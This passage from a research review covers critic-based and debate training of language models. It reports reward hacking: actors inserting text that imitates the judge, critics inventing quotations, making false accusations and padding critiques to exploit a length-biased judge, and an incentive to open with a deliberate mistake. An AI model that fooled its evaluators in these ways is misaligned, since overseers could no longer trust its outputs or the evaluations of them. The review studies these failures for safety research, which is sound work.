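The comments in training come from templates, not from a learned critic. Some challenge the answer, some ask the actor to check it, and some support it. They don't depend on whether the answer is right, so the actor can't do well by changing its answer whenever a comment challenges it.

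The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time. These are averages over three science benchmarks for Qwen3.5-9B, as percentages of all questions:

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9 | 3.7 | 45.0 |
| Reward for the four outcomes | 7.5 | 3.3 | 50.1 |
| With the weights above | 7.3 | 2.2 | 51.2 |
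| With more weight on the second answer | 8.1 | 1.7 | 53.0 |
| With a second model that settles the final answer | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.6 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the actor change its answers more often, but it turned almost as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Basing the reward on the four weighted outcomes increased the good changes and reduced the bad ones. The last step gave the best overall result, but the share of questions on which a right answer became wrong rose to 4.6%, higher than before any training. The second model also reasons about the question itself, so part of the gain may come from having another solver rather than from a better response to criticism.

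Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of repaired answers from 3.5% to 5.1%. But at 0.4, the actor repaired fewer answers and gave up more right ones.

An actor could also learn to begin with a deliberate mistake, because the weighting gives a higher reward for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right ones. The researchers apply the reward mainly to the second answer, which makes this less likely, and the 9B model's first answers became slightly more accurate. A 4B model's first answers became less accurate on all three benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points, but this could easily be chance.

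### Training by debate

A critic can also make it harder for an actor to mislead a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems as the actor and to argue as the critic that the solutions are wrong. The judge is a weaker model that stays fixed during training. It reads the solution and the critique, then decides eight times whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight decisions favour the actor, the actor's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

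The researchers compared this with training in which the same judge saw only the solution. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the 4.7-point gap.

Without the critic, the reward kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell. The actor began inserting comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and after 30% of training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's decisions remained reliable for much longer. The researchers looked for the same tricks late in debate training and didn't find them, although the actor still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

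This stability is valuable when nobody knows the correct answers, because developers then can't tell when accuracy has peaked. But debate training is slower. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the actor to solve problems.

The critic's reward also encourages false alarms, because it is just as high when the judge rejects a correct solution as when the judge rejects a wrong one. Early in training, the critic often acknowledged that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps that really were missing, but it also raised trivial objections, such as that a problem didn't specify real or complex numbers. The judge seldom accepted the trivial objections.

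In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They also report a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which critics misled the judge with spurious critiques even as the actor's accuracy rose.

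The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the actor of misreading the problem, and the judge was easy to sway. Letting the actor reply improved the judge's decisions and brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

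The researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the truth, but the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for its own verdict instead, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge.

The critic also had to learn along with the actor, since debate with fixed critics worked no better in preliminary experiments than training without a critic. All the experiments used maths problems with a definite answer. A judge may find it much harder to resist a persuasive critic on questions without one, such as whether an essay is good.

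### How raters' biases could reach the actor

If raters share a bias, it could reach the actor through the critic. For example, if raters tend to overlook errors in confident answers, they will give low ratings to critiques that point out these errors, and the critic will learn not to mention them. An actor trained on this critic's rewards will then learn to use confident wording, because it draws less criticism.

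Group-based training can magnify even a tiny bias, because the usual algorithm takes each score's difference from the group average and divides it by the spread of the group's scores. If two equally good critiques score 0.51 and 0.50 only because the first is longer, the average is 0.505 and the spread is 0.005, so the results are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 1 and 0. A bias towards length favours the longer critique every time, whereas random rating errors would favour it only about half the time. Rentschler and Roberts also leave out the division, but they do so because it gives some questions too much weight depending on their difficulty.

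Researchers have mostly argued that biases spread in this way but have not measured it. Li and colleagues, who developed ECHO, warn that a biased reward model could mislead the critic and, through it, the agent. The RM-NLHF researchers note that critiques from one group of people may not suit regions or cultures with other preferences. McAleese and colleagues raised a similar concern about CriticGPT. None of the three groups tested its concern.

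Parts of the route have direct evidence, but most of it comes from experiments that used models in place of human raters. In the debate experiments, the critic learned to write the long texts that the judge favoured. In the grade-school maths experiment, the evaluator tended to agree with assertions, and the actor learned to make them. Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can make a model better at convincing its human raters without making it more accurate, but their setup had no critic between the model and the raters.

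A direct test would use one set of critiques with two sets of ratings, one altered to favour a particular fault, such as ignoring errors in confident answers. Researchers could train a critic on each set of ratings, train an actor with each critic, and compare how often the actors are confidently wrong. Cen and colleagues did something similar when they damaged critiques of video descriptions before training, but they altered the critiques rather than people's ratings of them.
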